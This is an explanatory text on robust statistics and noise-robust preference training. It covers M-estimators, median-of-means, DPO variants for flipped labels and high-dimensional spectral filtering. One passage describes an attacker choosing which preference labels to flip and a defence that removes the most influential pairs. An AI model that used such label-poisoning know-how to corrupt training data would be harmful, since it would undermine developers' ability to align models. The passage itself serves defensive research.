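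An estimator that shifts along with the data cannot have a breakdown point above one half, because a majority of bad points could look like good data with a different centre. This limit does not apply to an estimator that always returns 5, which never breaks down but is useless because it does not use the data.

A high breakdown point guarantees only that the error is finite. With 40% contamination, the median hasn't broken down, but it can be off by almost one standard deviation. The breakdown point is also uninformative when the scale has limits. If the form had accepted only ratings from 1 to 10, one wrong rating could have moved the mean from 5 to at most 5.67.

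### M-estimators and their score functions

The mean minimises the sum of squared distances to the data, and the median minimises the sum of absolute distances. Huber generalised both by minimising Σρ(xᵢ − T) for some chosen loss ρ. The result is called an M-estimator. If ψ is the derivative of ρ, the estimate T solves

Σψ(xᵢ − T) = 0

The function ψ is the score function, and it determines how hard each point pulls on the estimate. An M-estimator's influence function is proportional to ψ, so one can choose how much influence outliers have by choosing ψ. With r for the distance between a point and the estimate, four common choices are:

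| Loss | Score ψ(r) | Pull of a very distant point |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | r | Grows without limit |
| Absolute error | +1 or −1, according to the sign of r | Constant |
| Huber loss with threshold k | r, but never above k or below −k | Constant |
| Tukey's biweight with threshold c | r(1 − (r/c)²)² for r between −c and c, otherwise 0 | Zero |

The Huber loss treats points near the estimate as the mean does and distant points as the median does. The biweight is redescending, meaning that a point's pull on the estimate first grows with distance and then falls back to zero.

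The thresholds have to suit the spread of the data. Common choices are k = 1.345 and c = 4.685, in units of the standard deviation. The nine ratings have a robust spread of 1.48, so the thresholds become about 2 and 7. The Huber estimate caps the deviation of the 95 at 2, and the deviations of the other eight ratings balance this when T = 5.25. The estimate would be the same if the typing error had been 1,000. The biweight gives the 95 no weight and returns 5.

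Loh points out that a poor estimate of the residuals' spread can make the method much less efficient. One common procedure is therefore to make a first fit, estimate the spread of its residuals robustly, and keep that estimate fixed while refining the fit.

### The price on clean data

In large samples, an M-estimator's variance is E[ψ²]/(E[ψ′])² divided by n, where ψ is the score function and ψ′ is its slope. The formula holds for symmetric distributions and needs a slight change for the median, whose score function jumps. The table shows the results for data in which most points are standard normal and the rest have errors ten times as large. Each variance is relative to the variance of the mean on clean data.

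| Method | Clean data | 1% contaminated | 10% contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 1.99 | 10.90 |
| Median | 1.57 | 1.60 | 1.90 |
| Huber, k = 1.345 | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.44 |
| Biweight, c = 4.685 | 1.05 | 1.07 | 1.23 |

Contaminating 1% of the data doubles the variance of the mean and makes it less precise than the median. The Huber estimator and the biweight are only about 5% less efficient than the mean on clean data, a small loss compared with their gain in efficiency on contaminated data.

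Huber also found the threshold that minimises the largest possible variance when the contamination is symmetric. It is about 1.95 for 1% contamination and 1.14 for 10%. At 10% contamination, a threshold of 1.14 keeps the relative variance from exceeding 1.49, however large the errors are. The limit for the median is 1.94, and there is no limit for the mean.

Assuming symmetric errors is convenient because they then cancel on average. But human mistakes often lean one way, which adds bias as well as variance. Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar (2001), in *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location*, drop the assumption and choose estimators by bias and variance together.

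### Local minima

The biweight gives better results, but its loss is harder to minimize. The Huber loss is convex, so an algorithm that keeps moving downhill will reach the best estimate from any starting point. The biweight's total loss can have several local minima with flat regions between them.

With the nine ratings, T = 95 also satisfies the biweight equation, because the mistyped rating is then at distance zero and the genuine ones are too far away to have any influence. The total loss is much higher there than at 5, but an algorithm that starts near 95 will stay there. Starting from the mean, 15, fails too. Every rating is more than 7 away, so none has any influence and the algorithm stops at once with an answer of 15. Starting from the median gives the right answer.

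Huber (1984), in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators*, proved that the breakdown point is one half whenever ψ is bounded and never decreases. The same holds for redescending estimators whose loss is unbounded. The biweight's loss levels off, so it can break down slightly sooner. Suppose the good data are standard normal and all the bad points lie at one distant spot. The good points are spread out, so they add some loss even at the best estimate, whereas the bad points would add none if the estimate moved to them. With c = 4.685, moving the estimate to the bad points therefore gives a lower total loss once they make up about 47% of the data.

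### Outliers among the inputs

In regression, a data point can be extreme in its input as well as its output. A point's influence on the fitted line is proportional to ψ(residual) times the input, so limiting ψ doesn't limit the influence of a point with a very large input, called a leverage point.

For example, suppose we fit a line through the origin to five correct points, with y = 0 at x = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and a wrong one, with y = 100 at x = 100. Moving the slope from 0 to 1 adds 6 to the total absolute error on the correct points but removes 100 from the error on the wrong one. The wrong point therefore outweighs the five correct ones even under robust losses. The best slope is 1 under absolute error and almost exactly 1 under the Huber loss with k = 1.

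Loh describes two kinds of remedy. One gives less weight to points with extreme inputs, whatever their residuals. The other, least trimmed squares, minimizes the sum of only the smallest squared residuals. If it leaves out one of the six residuals, it finds the correct slope of 0. But its objective can have many local minima, and the method can be hard to compute.

Leverage also matters for reward models, because an answer with extreme internal features can have a large effect on the model's weights. This can happen even though the Bradley-Terry loss has a bounded score function. For any single label, the derivative of the loss with respect to the reward gap is never larger than 1 in absolute value.

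### Median-of-means for heavy-tailed data

Sometimes every data point is correct, but the distribution has heavy tails and the goal is to estimate its mean. If the distribution is skewed, the median isn't suitable because it estimates a different quantity. The sample mean estimates the right quantity, but a single huge value can make it very inaccurate.

Median-of-means is a compromise between the two:

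1. Divide the n data points at random into k groups of equal size.
2. Calculate the mean of each group.
3. Take the median of the k group means.

With the mistyped ratings, the groups might be (4, 5, 6), (4, 5, 95) and (5, 5, 6). Their means are 5, 34.67 and 5.33, so the estimate is 5.33. A different division could give a slightly different answer.

Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, give the guarantee. If the data are independent and have standard deviation σ, and one uses k = 8 log(1/δ) groups, rounded up, then with probability at least 1 − δ

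error ≤ σ · √(32 log(1/δ)/n)

To prove this, let m be the number of points in each group. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often any variable can be far from its mean, each group mean has at least a 3/4 chance of being within 2σ/√m of the true mean. The median of the group means can be further away than that only if at least half of the group means are. On average, at most a quarter of them are, so the probability that at least half are is no more than e^(−k/8), which is at most δ.

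A failure probability of one in a million requires 111 groups. With 100 points in each, the error is guaranteed to be at most 0.2σ. For the ordinary mean of the same 11,100 points, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that the error is at most 9.5σ, and Lugosi and Mendelson note that this bound can't be improved much without assuming more about the distribution. If the data were normal, the mean's error would be at most about 0.05σ with the same failure probability.

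Median-of-means has a better guarantee than the mean only when one wants very high confidence. At a failure probability δ of 5%, its error bound is 9.8σ/√n, compared with 4.5σ/√n for the mean. The two bounds are equal at a failure probability of around 0.6%. The number of groups also depends on δ, so one has to choose the confidence level in advance. Lugosi and Mendelson show that no single estimator can give this kind of guarantee at all confidence levels if one knows only that the variance is finite. On well-behaved data, median-of-means can have an efficiency of 64%, the same as the median.

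An estimator by Olivier Catoni nearly matches the mean's performance on normal data, with a guaranteed error of about 0.05σ in the same example. It is an M-estimator whose score function grows only logarithmically, but using it requires knowing σ or an upper limit on it.

Median-of-means tolerates a limited number of bad points. Each one can spoil at most one group, so moving the estimate arbitrarily far in the example would require bad points in 56 groups. That takes as few as 56 bad points, or 0.5% of the 11,100 in the data. A trimmed mean can offer a similar guarantee for heavy tails, and Lugosi and Mendelson emphasise that it also withstands adversarial contamination.

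The guarantee can also be too loose to be useful when σ is large. The trading strategy described earlier earns 2 on 99.9% of days and loses 5,000 on the others, for an average of −3. With 100 days in each group, about nine groups in ten contain no loss, so the median-of-means estimate will almost certainly be 2. That estimate is off by 5, but it satisfies the guarantee, which allows an error of about 32 because the standard deviation is 158. The ordinary mean of 11,100 days would correctly be negative about 98.6% of the time.

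### Why robust losses don't prevent overfitting

Limiting how far a few data points can pull the fit protects against outliers, but the model may still overfit if nothing limits how closely it can follow all the data points. A method that limits overfitting can likewise remain sensitive to outliers.

Suppose the true value of y is 0 everywhere, and the readings at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 1, −1, 1 and −1. These readings contain ordinary noise but no outliers. A cubic curve has four coefficients, so it can pass through all four points exactly. A very strong regularisation penalty on the slope and curvature would leave a flat line. The table shows what each model predicts at x = 4, first with these readings and then with the first reading changed from 1 to 101. The Huber threshold is 2.

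| Model and loss | Readings 1, −1, 1, −1 | Readings 101, −1, 1, −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cubic, squared error | −15 | −115 |
| Cubic, Huber loss | −15 | −115 |
| Flat line, squared error | 0 | 25 |
| Flat line, Huber loss | 0 | 0.33 |

Neither the Huber loss nor the biweight would change the cubic. A robust loss reduces the influence of points with large residuals, but the cubic passes through every point, so even the outlier has a residual of zero. A large neural network that can memorise its training labels has the same problem. A robust loss can help it only before it has fitted the wrong labels, while their residuals are still large.

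The flat line doesn't overfit, but under squared error the outlier still moves it to 25. A penalty on the height of the line would reduce this error, but it would also shrink the estimate when all the readings are accurate. If the penalty is λ times the squared height, the estimate is the sum of the readings divided by 4 + λ. Lowering the estimate from 25 to 1 would take λ = 96, and with that penalty four perfect readings of 10 would produce an estimate of 0.4.

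## Can preference training withstand wrong labels?

Preference training can work despite a large share of wrong labels if the mistakes are random and most pairs have a clearly better answer. Human preference data often violate one or both conditions. Researchers have modified the DPO loss in several ways to reduce the effect of wrong labels. Some versions correct for the overall share of wrong labels, while others give less weight to individual pairs whose labels look wrong.

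### How many labels are wrong

A common test case is HH, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which people judged which of two answers was more helpful or less harmful. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, estimated that about 25% of its labels are wrong. They trained Phi-2, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, on the original labels with a robust loss, then calculated the share from the probabilities the trained model gave those labels, without having anyone relabel the data. They also cite three earlier papers for the claim that more than 25% of the feedback in HH is inconsistent, and others that put the noise in preference datasets at 20–40%.

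OpenAI's labellers for InstructGPT agreed with each other 73% of the time, which gives a rough comparison. If every pair had one right answer and labellers made independent mistakes at the same rate, 16% of the labels would be wrong. The real share could be lower, because people also disagree about answers that are almost equally good, or higher, because mistakes that all the labellers share don't show up as disagreement.

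### Correcting for an overall flip rate

In DPO, the margin g of a pair is β times the policy's shift towards the answer labelled better. The policy's implied probability that the label is correct is σ(g), and the ordinary loss is −log σ(g). Suppose a random share ε of the labels are reversed.

Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, uses label smoothing. It treats every label as if it had a probability ε of being wrong:

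−(1 − ε) · log σ(g) − ε · log σ(−g)

For a single label, this loss is lowest where σ(g) = 1 − ε. With ε = 0.1 the best margin is 2.2, whereas under ordinary DPO it is infinite. Label smoothing therefore reduces overfitting, but it doesn't correct the bias from wrong labels. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derived a loss that does, called robust DPO or rDPO. It subtracts the second term instead of adding it:

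[ −(1 − ε) · log σ(g) + ε · log σ(−g) ] / (1 − 2ε)

Averaged over random flips, this equals the ordinary loss on the correct label. In the earlier example, the pair has a true reward gap of 2 and 10% of its labels are flipped. With unlimited labels, DPO learns a gap of 1.42, cDPO learns 1.07 and rDPO learns the true gap of 2. cDPO does worse than DPO because it smooths labels that the flips have already made less decisive.

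Chowdhury and colleagues show that if a fraction ε of labels is flipped, rDPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO would need with clean labels. That is 1.6 times as many at 10% flips, 4 times at 25% and 25 times at 40%. The correction also makes memorisation more harmful. At ε = 0.1, the gradient of the loss with respect to the margin never falls below 0.125 in magnitude, however large the margin is. If the network can treat each pair separately and each pair has one label, the loss has no minimum.

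Chowdhury and colleagues tested the method on movie reviews. GPT-2 large, an older language model, had to continue the first 20 tokens of a review in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. With 40% of the 10,000 training labels flipped, the average reward was 0.88 for DPO, 0.83 for cDPO and 0.99 for rDPO, which matched DPO trained on clean labels. The smoothed loss did help when they trained a separate reward model and then used reinforcement learning. The average reward was then 0.78 with the ordinary loss, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with the unbiased correction. The developer has to know the flip rate or tune it by cross-validation, and the guarantee assumes the rate is the same for every pair.

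### Giving pairs different weights

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, give every pair its own error term δ, so that its label has probability σ(g + δ). A penalty of λ|δ| keeps most of these terms at zero. When the model strongly disagrees with a label, δ can explain the label so that the model doesn't have to. For a given model, the best value is

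δ = max( 0, log(1/λ − 1) − g )

With λ = 0.6, a pair at a margin of −4 gets δ = 3.6, and its pull on the model is 0.6 instead of 0.98. The pull never exceeds λ, so this method, R3M, limits a wrong label's influence but doesn't remove it, much like the Huber loss. Bukharin and colleagues prove that the learned rewards approach the true ones if the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the dataset, a condition that a constant error rate such as 10% doesn't meet.

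Bukharin and colleagues tested R3M on three simulated robots with artificial labels. The labeller made more mistakes on close pairs in one version, gave too much weight to the most recent moments in another, and mislabelled the pairs with the largest true difference in a third. R3M beat the standard loss in 26 of 27 settings. In the best case, a hopping robot reached 65% of the return it achieved with the true reward, up from 36% with the standard loss. Wrong labels on the pairs with the largest true difference did the most damage. At the highest rate of these mistakes, a running robot reached 9% of its true-reward return with the standard loss and 21% with R3M. R3M also improved DPO on dialogue and summarisation with a 7-billion-parameter model, which they took as a sign that the original data contained a small percentage of wrong labels.

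Distributionally robust methods make no assumption about how labels go wrong. They consider a range of distributions close to the observed data and train for the worst of them. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) lists versions that measure closeness in different ways. Preparing for the worst case could backfire with wrong labels, because it can shift weight to the pairs with the highest loss, and many of those have wrong labels. Dr. DPO, which Wu and colleagues published in 2024, has a formula that works the other way:

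−β′ · log( average of σ(g)^(1/β′) )

This loss multiplies each pair's usual weight by σ(g)^(1/β′), up to a common factor. With β′ = 1, a pair with a margin of −4 gets a multiplier about 49 times smaller than a pair with a margin of 2.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, let the flip rate vary from pair to pair. Their method, FA-DPO, uses the exact probability of seeing the label:

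−log[ (1 − εₓ) · σ(g) + εₓ · σ(−g) ]

A logistic regression predicts the flip rate εₓ from features of the pair, such as the answers' lengths, their probabilities under the policy and their implicit rewards under DPO. If εₓ is above one half, the loss pushes the policy towards the answer labelled as worse. Training alternates between updating this flip model and updating the policy.

### Hölder-DPO

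Fujisawa and colleagues wanted a redescending DPO loss, in which a label loses its influence as the model's estimated probability that the label is correct falls towards zero. They started from the influence function, which shows that a small share of flipped pairs moves the learned parameters roughly in proportion to the average gradient on those pairs. In DPO, that gradient is the weight σ(−g) multiplied by the change in the network that would favour one answer over the other. As g falls towards minus infinity, the weight rises to 1, so the flipped label keeps its full influence. With ε = 0.1, cDPO lowers this limit to 0.9 and rDPO raises it to 1.125.

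Their loss, Hölder-DPO, multiplies the DPO weight by a power of the probability that the model gives to the label:

weight = σ(g)^γ · σ(−g)

The number γ sets how quickly the influence disappears. The table compares the weights for a label that matches the model's preference (g = 4), one where the model has no clear preference, and one that strongly conflicts with its preference. A negative weight means training reduces the margin.

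| Method | g = 4 | g = 0 | g = −4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| cDPO, ε = 0.1 | −0.08 | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| rDPO, ε = 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.63 | 1.11 |
| R3M, λ = 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| FA-DPO, εₓ = 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1, before rescaling | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.0003 |

Fujisawa and colleagues state that none of the earlier losses they examined, including Dr. DPO, is redescending. That is hard to reconcile with the formula they print for Dr. DPO, whose derivative gives a weight that also goes to zero. With β′ = 0.5, Dr. DPO would have the same weights as Hölder-DPO at γ = 2, apart from a common factor. FA-DPO's weight also goes to zero at any fixed flip rate between 0 and one half, although more slowly.

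The name comes from the Hölder divergence, a family of measures of the difference between two distributions. It includes the KL divergence, which ordinary DPO minimises. The version that Fujisawa and colleagues chose contains an integral over all possible pairs, and they replace it with an average over the dataset, an approximation they call coarse. The loss they actually train on is

−(1 + γ) · σ(g)^γ + γ · σ(g)^(1+γ)

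This approximation changes the weight to γ(1 + γ) · σ(g)^γ · σ(−g)². At γ = 2 and a margin of −4, the weight is 0.0019, or 0.5% of its value at zero margin, so a label that the model strongly contradicts still has almost no effect.

At γ = 2, the loss on a label and the loss on the opposite label add up to −1. If annotators flip a random share ε of the labels, the average loss is therefore (1 − 2ε) times the loss on clean labels, minus ε. The same policy minimises both, for any flip rate below one half. Random flips only weaken the signal, to a fifth of its original strength at 40% flips. The drawback is that the policy doesn't learn how strong a preference is. If 60% of people prefer answer A, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so the policy moves towards certainty just as it would if everyone preferred A.

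### Estimating the share of wrong labels

If the loss ignores the wrong labels, the model is fitted only to the correct part of the data, which has a total weight of 1 − ε. Fujisawa and colleagues add a scaling factor to the model and solve for its best value, which should then be close to 1 − ε. Their formula simplifies to

ε = 1 − (average of σ(g)) · (average of σ(g)^γ) / (average of σ(g)^(1+γ))

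where the averages run over all the labels in the dataset. If the model gives every correct label a probability of 1 and every wrong one a probability of 0, all three averages are 1 − ε, and the formula is exact. To find the wrong labels, the method sorts the pairs by σ(g) and flags the lowest share ε of them.

The formula also counts uncertainty as error. Suppose no label is wrong, but the model gives half the labels a probability of 0.9 and the other half a probability of 0.5 because the two answers are about equally good. With γ = 2, the averages are 0.7, 0.53 and 0.427, so the estimated error rate is 13%. Close pairs could likewise account for some of the 25% estimated for HH.

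The estimate can also be too low. Fujisawa and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in the movie-review task and tried several values of γ. The last column below follows from the two before it.

| γ | Average reward | Estimated share of wrong labels | Flagged labels that were wrong | Wrong labels found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 25% | 64% | 40% |
| 2 | 0.94 | 24% | 93% | 55% |
| 4 | 0.94 | 31% | 89% | 69% |
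| 6 | 0.96 | 41% | 83% | 86% |
| 8 | 0.95 | 44% | 79% | 86% |

The default setting, also used for HH, was γ = 2. On the movie reviews, it gave accurate estimates of the share of flipped labels when up to 20% were flipped, but an estimate of only 24% when the true share was 40%. An estimate of 25% for a new dataset could therefore mean that a quarter of the labels are wrong, that many more are, or that the data contain many close pairs.

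### Experiments with Hölder-DPO

On the movie reviews, Hölder-DPO had a higher average reward than DPO, cDPO, rDPO and Dr. DPO at flip rates from 10% to 40%, and its reward fell only slightly as the rate rose. The other methods stopped improving early in training, while Hölder-DPO kept improving.

The next test used Golden HH, a version of HH in which GPT-4 answers replace low-quality ones. Fujisawa and colleagues trained Phi-2 and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 42,500 pairs, with up to 40% of the labels flipped. GPT-4 compared each policy's answers with the preferred answers in the test set. Hölder-DPO had the highest win rate with both models, and with Phi-2 it was the only method to win more than half the comparisons. It also estimated the flip rate and found the flipped labels almost perfectly.

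They then trained two larger models on OASST1, a collection of conversations in 35 languages, with 40% of the labels flipped. The table gives the win rates according to GPT-4.

| Method | Ministral, 8 billion parameters | NeMo, 12 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.0% | 60.2% |
| rDPO | 57.4% | 59.9% |
| Dr. DPO | 60.6% | 62.0% |
| Hölder-DPO | 63.1% | 64.7% |

The improvement over DPO is about 5 percentage points in each case. Dr. DPO came second both times, which is consistent with the two losses being similar.

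The last experiment used Hölder-DPO as a filter. The researchers trained Phi-2 with it on the original HH data, removed the pairs it flagged and trained new policies on the rest, which improved every method. Plain DPO and Dr. DPO on the cleaned data both had higher win rates than Hölder-DPO on the original data. A likely reason is that a robust loss also gives little weight to difficult pairs with correct labels, which DPO can learn from once the wrong labels are removed.

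Filtering lets people inspect the removed pairs before training. When Fujisawa and colleagues inspected theirs, they often found harmful requests that a model should refuse, where both answers gave the information. Removing these pairs may well improve a policy, but people who ranked two bad answers inconsistently didn't necessarily make a mistake. Fujisawa and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats minority judgements as noise, which is unsuitable when annotators disagree for good reason.

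### Recognising a wrong label

The theory behind Hölder-DPO assumes that a model trained on clean data would give almost every wrong label a probability close to zero. Random flips satisfy this assumption if the pairs have large reward gaps. At γ = 2, a flipped label on a pair with a true reward gap of 4 contributes 0.0003 to the quantity that the theory requires to be small. With a gap of 1, it contributes 0.07, about 220 times as much.

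Golden HH has unusually clear pairs. When Xu and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model with DPO on its original labels, the model ranked 98.9% of the test pairs correctly. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers scored by an AI model, the same procedure reached only 68.2%, even though they had removed the closest pairs from the test set, so the model disagreed with almost a third of the test labels before anyone flipped any. Near-perfect detection of flipped labels on Golden HH is therefore weak evidence that detection would work as well on harder data.

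No method can tell reliably from one label whether an annotator made a mistake on a close pair. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, prove this for the case where the true reward gap d is known and a flip is as likely as not. Even the best possible test is then wrong with probability

1 / (1 + e^|d|)

An honest label contradicts the true preference 27% of the time when the gap is 1, 12% when it is 2 and 1.8% when it is 4. If 10% of labels are flipped, a label that contradicts the true preference is more likely to be a flip than an honest opinion only when the gap exceeds 2.2. Finding every flip in a dataset of n pairs requires gaps of about log n, which is roughly 10 for 20,000 pairs. People almost never disagree when the gap is that large.

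Luo and colleagues also measured how well their method, RW-DPO, detects wrong labels in practice. It estimates a reliability weight for each label, using the label as given at 1, ignoring it at one half and reversing it at 0. When a language model was trained on about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs with some labels randomly flipped, RW-DPO flagged 30–31% of the flipped labels and 11–13% of the others. With 20% of labels flipped, that comes to about 1,200 wrong labels and 1,900 correct ones.

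### Errors with a pattern

A robust loss can worsen the effect of wrong labels when the mistakes follow a pattern that the model can learn. Suppose people choose a fluent but false answer over a correct one 80% of the time on medical questions. A model that can recognise medical questions will learn to predict that people prefer the false answer. A redescending loss then gives almost no weight to the 20% of labels that are right, and a filter removes them as mistakes.

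Xu and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels that depend on the pair. They trained a logistic model to give each pair a flip probability based on its features, and flipped the label when that probability exceeded 0.8. The table shows the percentage of clean test pairs that a policy ranked correctly after training with 40% of the labels flipped.

| Method | UltraFeedback, 1 billion parameters | Golden HH, 1 billion | UltraFeedback, Llama 8 billion | UltraFeedback, Mistral 7 billion |
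|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 51.9 | 58.6 | 65.0 | 62.1 |
| cDPO | 53.9 | 60.9 | 65.7 | 63.2 |
| rDPO | 47.7 | 56.8 | 64.0 | 63.1 |
| ROPO | 54.1 | 62.0 | 66.6 | 64.4 |
| FA-DPO | 70.8 | 98.8 | 78.9 | 78.5 |

ROPO, another robust method, learns a weight for each pair but can't reverse a label. Methods that correct for a constant flip rate were hardly better than DPO, and rDPO was usually worse. FA-DPO performed almost as well as training on the original labels.

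FA-DPO had an advantage in this test because the simulated mistakes came from the same kind of logistic model that it uses to predict them. Xu and colleagues made the task harder by giving it only the length-based features. The method can work because the policy learns a general idea of quality from the correctly labelled pairs, and the flip model then learns that labels contradicting this idea are concentrated among pairs of a certain length. But if people judge long answers by different standards, the same procedure would wrongly "correct" their honest preferences. The features also record how much the two answers differ in length but not which is longer, so the flip model can learn that labels are less reliable when the lengths differ greatly, but not that annotators favour the longer answer.

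In simulations by Luo and colleagues, labeling mistakes tied to an irrelevant feature were much harder to undo. They used a simple linear model and measured the angle between the learned preference direction and the true one. With the wrong labels, DPO was off by an average of 34 degrees and RW-DPO by 32 degrees, while a model trained with every label corrected was off by 9 degrees. They tuned each method on clean validation data, which a developer may not have.

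An attacker can also choose which labels to flip. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, designed a defence for when the attacker can flip at most K labels. It removes the K pairs whose answers' features are furthest apart, whatever their labels, rather than trying to find the flipped ones. In a log-linear policy, flipping a label changes the gradient by a fixed amount proportional to that distance, so the attacker can then use only the less influential pairs. This resembles giving less weight to leverage points in regression and has a similar drawback, since the removed pairs would have been among the most informative if their labels were right.

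### Comparisons by other researchers

Researchers who propose a loss usually report that it beats the others. Chowdhury and colleagues obtained an average reward of 0.99 for rDPO on movie reviews with 40% of the labels flipped. Fujisawa and colleagues used almost the same task and reported that rDPO did worse than Hölder-DPO, which reached 0.94 at the default setting. The training procedures differed, so we can't tell from the two numbers which loss is better, but the disagreement shows how much the ranking can depend on the set-up.

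Luo and colleagues compared their method with several earlier ones on UltraFeedback, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and randomly flipped labels. They gave cDPO and rDPO the true flip rate. A reward model compared each policy's answers with those of a policy trained with DPO on the original labels, so 50% means the two policies did equally well.

| Method | No flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
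|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| cDPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| rDPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

rDPO did better than DPO and cDPO did worse, which matches the theory. PLC-DPO, by Cho and colleagues (2026), uses the margin to estimate whether each label is right, wrong or a tie, and mixes the corresponding losses. Neither its win rate nor RW-DPO's fell as the flip rate rose.

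PLC-DPO did this without finding the wrong labels. Luo and colleagues found that the share of its corrections falling on flipped pairs equaled the flip rate, as it would if the method corrected pairs at random. RW-DPO was more selective, with 26–51% of its correction on flipped pairs, but its win rates were about the same. Both methods also beat DPO on data with no flipped labels. Some of their benefit may therefore come from reducing overfitting in general, so a good win rate on noisy data doesn't show that a method can identify mistakes.

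Luo and colleagues describe Hölder-DPO but didn't test it, and neither did Xu and colleagues. All the results for it given here come from the researchers who designed it.

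## Do robust estimators still work with billions of parameters?

Since 2016, researchers have had efficient robust estimators whose error doesn't grow with the number of dimensions. But these estimators need far more data points than dimensions, and the good data points must resemble one another. Fine-tuning a large language model usually violates both conditions. Developers mostly rely on simpler measures such as gradient clipping, which limits the size of each training step but can't detect a wrong label.

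### The median in many dimensions

When 10% of the data is contaminated, the median of a standard normal quantity can be off by 0.14. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each coordinate separately, so in d dimensions every coordinate can be off by that much. These errors can combine to a distance of 0.14 · √d, which is 1.4 in 100 dimensions, 14 in 10,000 and about 4,400 in a billion. The ordinary mean of a million clean points in 10,000 dimensions is off by about 0.1.

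The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the data. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) shows that its error can also grow with √d. Every data point pulls on the estimate with a force of 1, whatever its distance. The clean points lie about √d away in random directions, so their pulls mostly cancel. When the estimate is a distance s from the true centre, each clean point pulls it back with an average force of only about s/√d. Bad points that all lie in one direction pull with their full force. With 10% contamination in 10,000 dimensions, the forces balance when the estimate is about 11 from the centre.

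The Tukey median avoids this problem by considering the data from every direction. Its error is proportional to the contamination fraction ε, whatever the dimension d. Diakonikolas and Kane explain in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) that computing the Tukey median is NP-hard in general, and the exact method they describe for matching its accuracy takes time exponential in d. In 1997, Huber doubted that the robust regression methods of the day could handle even a table of 2,000 rows and 50 columns.

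### The spectral filter

Deleting the points furthest from the centre can fail in high dimensions, because bad points can do damage at an ordinary distance. Clean points in 10,000 dimensions lie about 100 from the centre, give or take 0.7. Suppose 10% of the data have the same random scatter but are shifted by 10 in one shared direction. Their typical distance is 100.5, so distance hardly distinguishes them from clean points, yet they move the mean by 1. If the shift is spread evenly over all the coordinates, the bad points are 0.1 too high in each one. The coordinate-wise median then moves by about 0.01 per coordinate, for a total error of about 1, so it does no better than the mean.

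The bad points are easy to see along the shared direction, where clean points have a variance of 1 and the contaminated data have a variance of 10. In general, a share ε of bad points can move the mean by s only if they lie s/ε away on average in some direction, and this adds about s²/ε to the variance in that direction. Bad points scattered in random directions may be impossible to tell from good ones, but they mostly cancel out, so the estimator doesn't have to find them.

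The spectral filter uses this connection between a shift in the mean and extra variance:

1. Compute the mean and the covariance matrix of the data.
2. Find the direction in which the data vary most (the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix).
3. If the variance in that direction is about what clean data would have, stop and return the mean.
4. Otherwise, measure how far each point lies from the mean along that direction, remove the most extreme points, and return to step 1.

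In the example, the clean points lie around −1 along the top direction and the bad points around 9, measured from the contaminated mean. Removing every point more than 5 from that mean along this direction deletes nearly all the bad points and almost none of the clean ones.

Step 4 depends on what one knows about the clean data. If they are normally distributed, the filter uses a cutoff beyond which there are several times more points than a normal distribution would produce. At least two thirds of the points it removes are bad. If one knows only an upper limit on the variance, good points can also be extreme, so the filter chooses the cutoff at random. It scores the most extreme points by their squared distance along the top direction, draws a number between zero and the highest score, and removes the points that score above it. On average, it removes at least as many bad points as good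 ones.

The table gives the filter's error and the number of data points it needs, leaving out constant factors and, for the sample sizes, logarithms.

| Clean data | Error of the filter | Lowest possible error | Data points needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, with known covariance | ε · √log(1/ε) | ε | d/ε² |
| Variance at most σ² in every direction | σ · √ε | σ · √ε | d/ε |

None of the errors depends on d. With ε = 0.01 and σ = 1, the two formulas for the filter give 0.02 and 0.1. More data can't reduce the error below the limits in the third column, because an adversary can contaminate two different clean distributions so that they look identical.

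Diakonikolas and Kane report evidence that no efficient algorithm can close the gap in the first row if the adversary can see the data before replacing points. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, list robust estimation among several problems where every efficient algorithm may fall short of the best statistically possible result.

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017), in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, found that a direct implementation of the first version of the filter often removed no outliers, because its thresholds were set too cautiously. They tuned the thresholds on the data, and in simulations with hundreds of dimensions the remaining error was almost indistinguishable from ordinary sampling error. They also tried the method on genetic data from Europeans, in which the two main directions of variation roughly reproduce a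 map of Europe. A small number of corrupted samples distorted the map beyond recognition, and the filter recovered it.

### Filtering gradients

Training a model involves estimating a mean at every step, because the gradient that updates the parameters is an average over examples. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) therefore applies the filter to gradients. The method first trains a model on all the data as usual. It then computes each example's gradient at the trained parameters, finds the direction in which these gradients vary most, and removes the examples with the most extreme gradients in that direction. It retrains on the remaining examples and repeats these steps.

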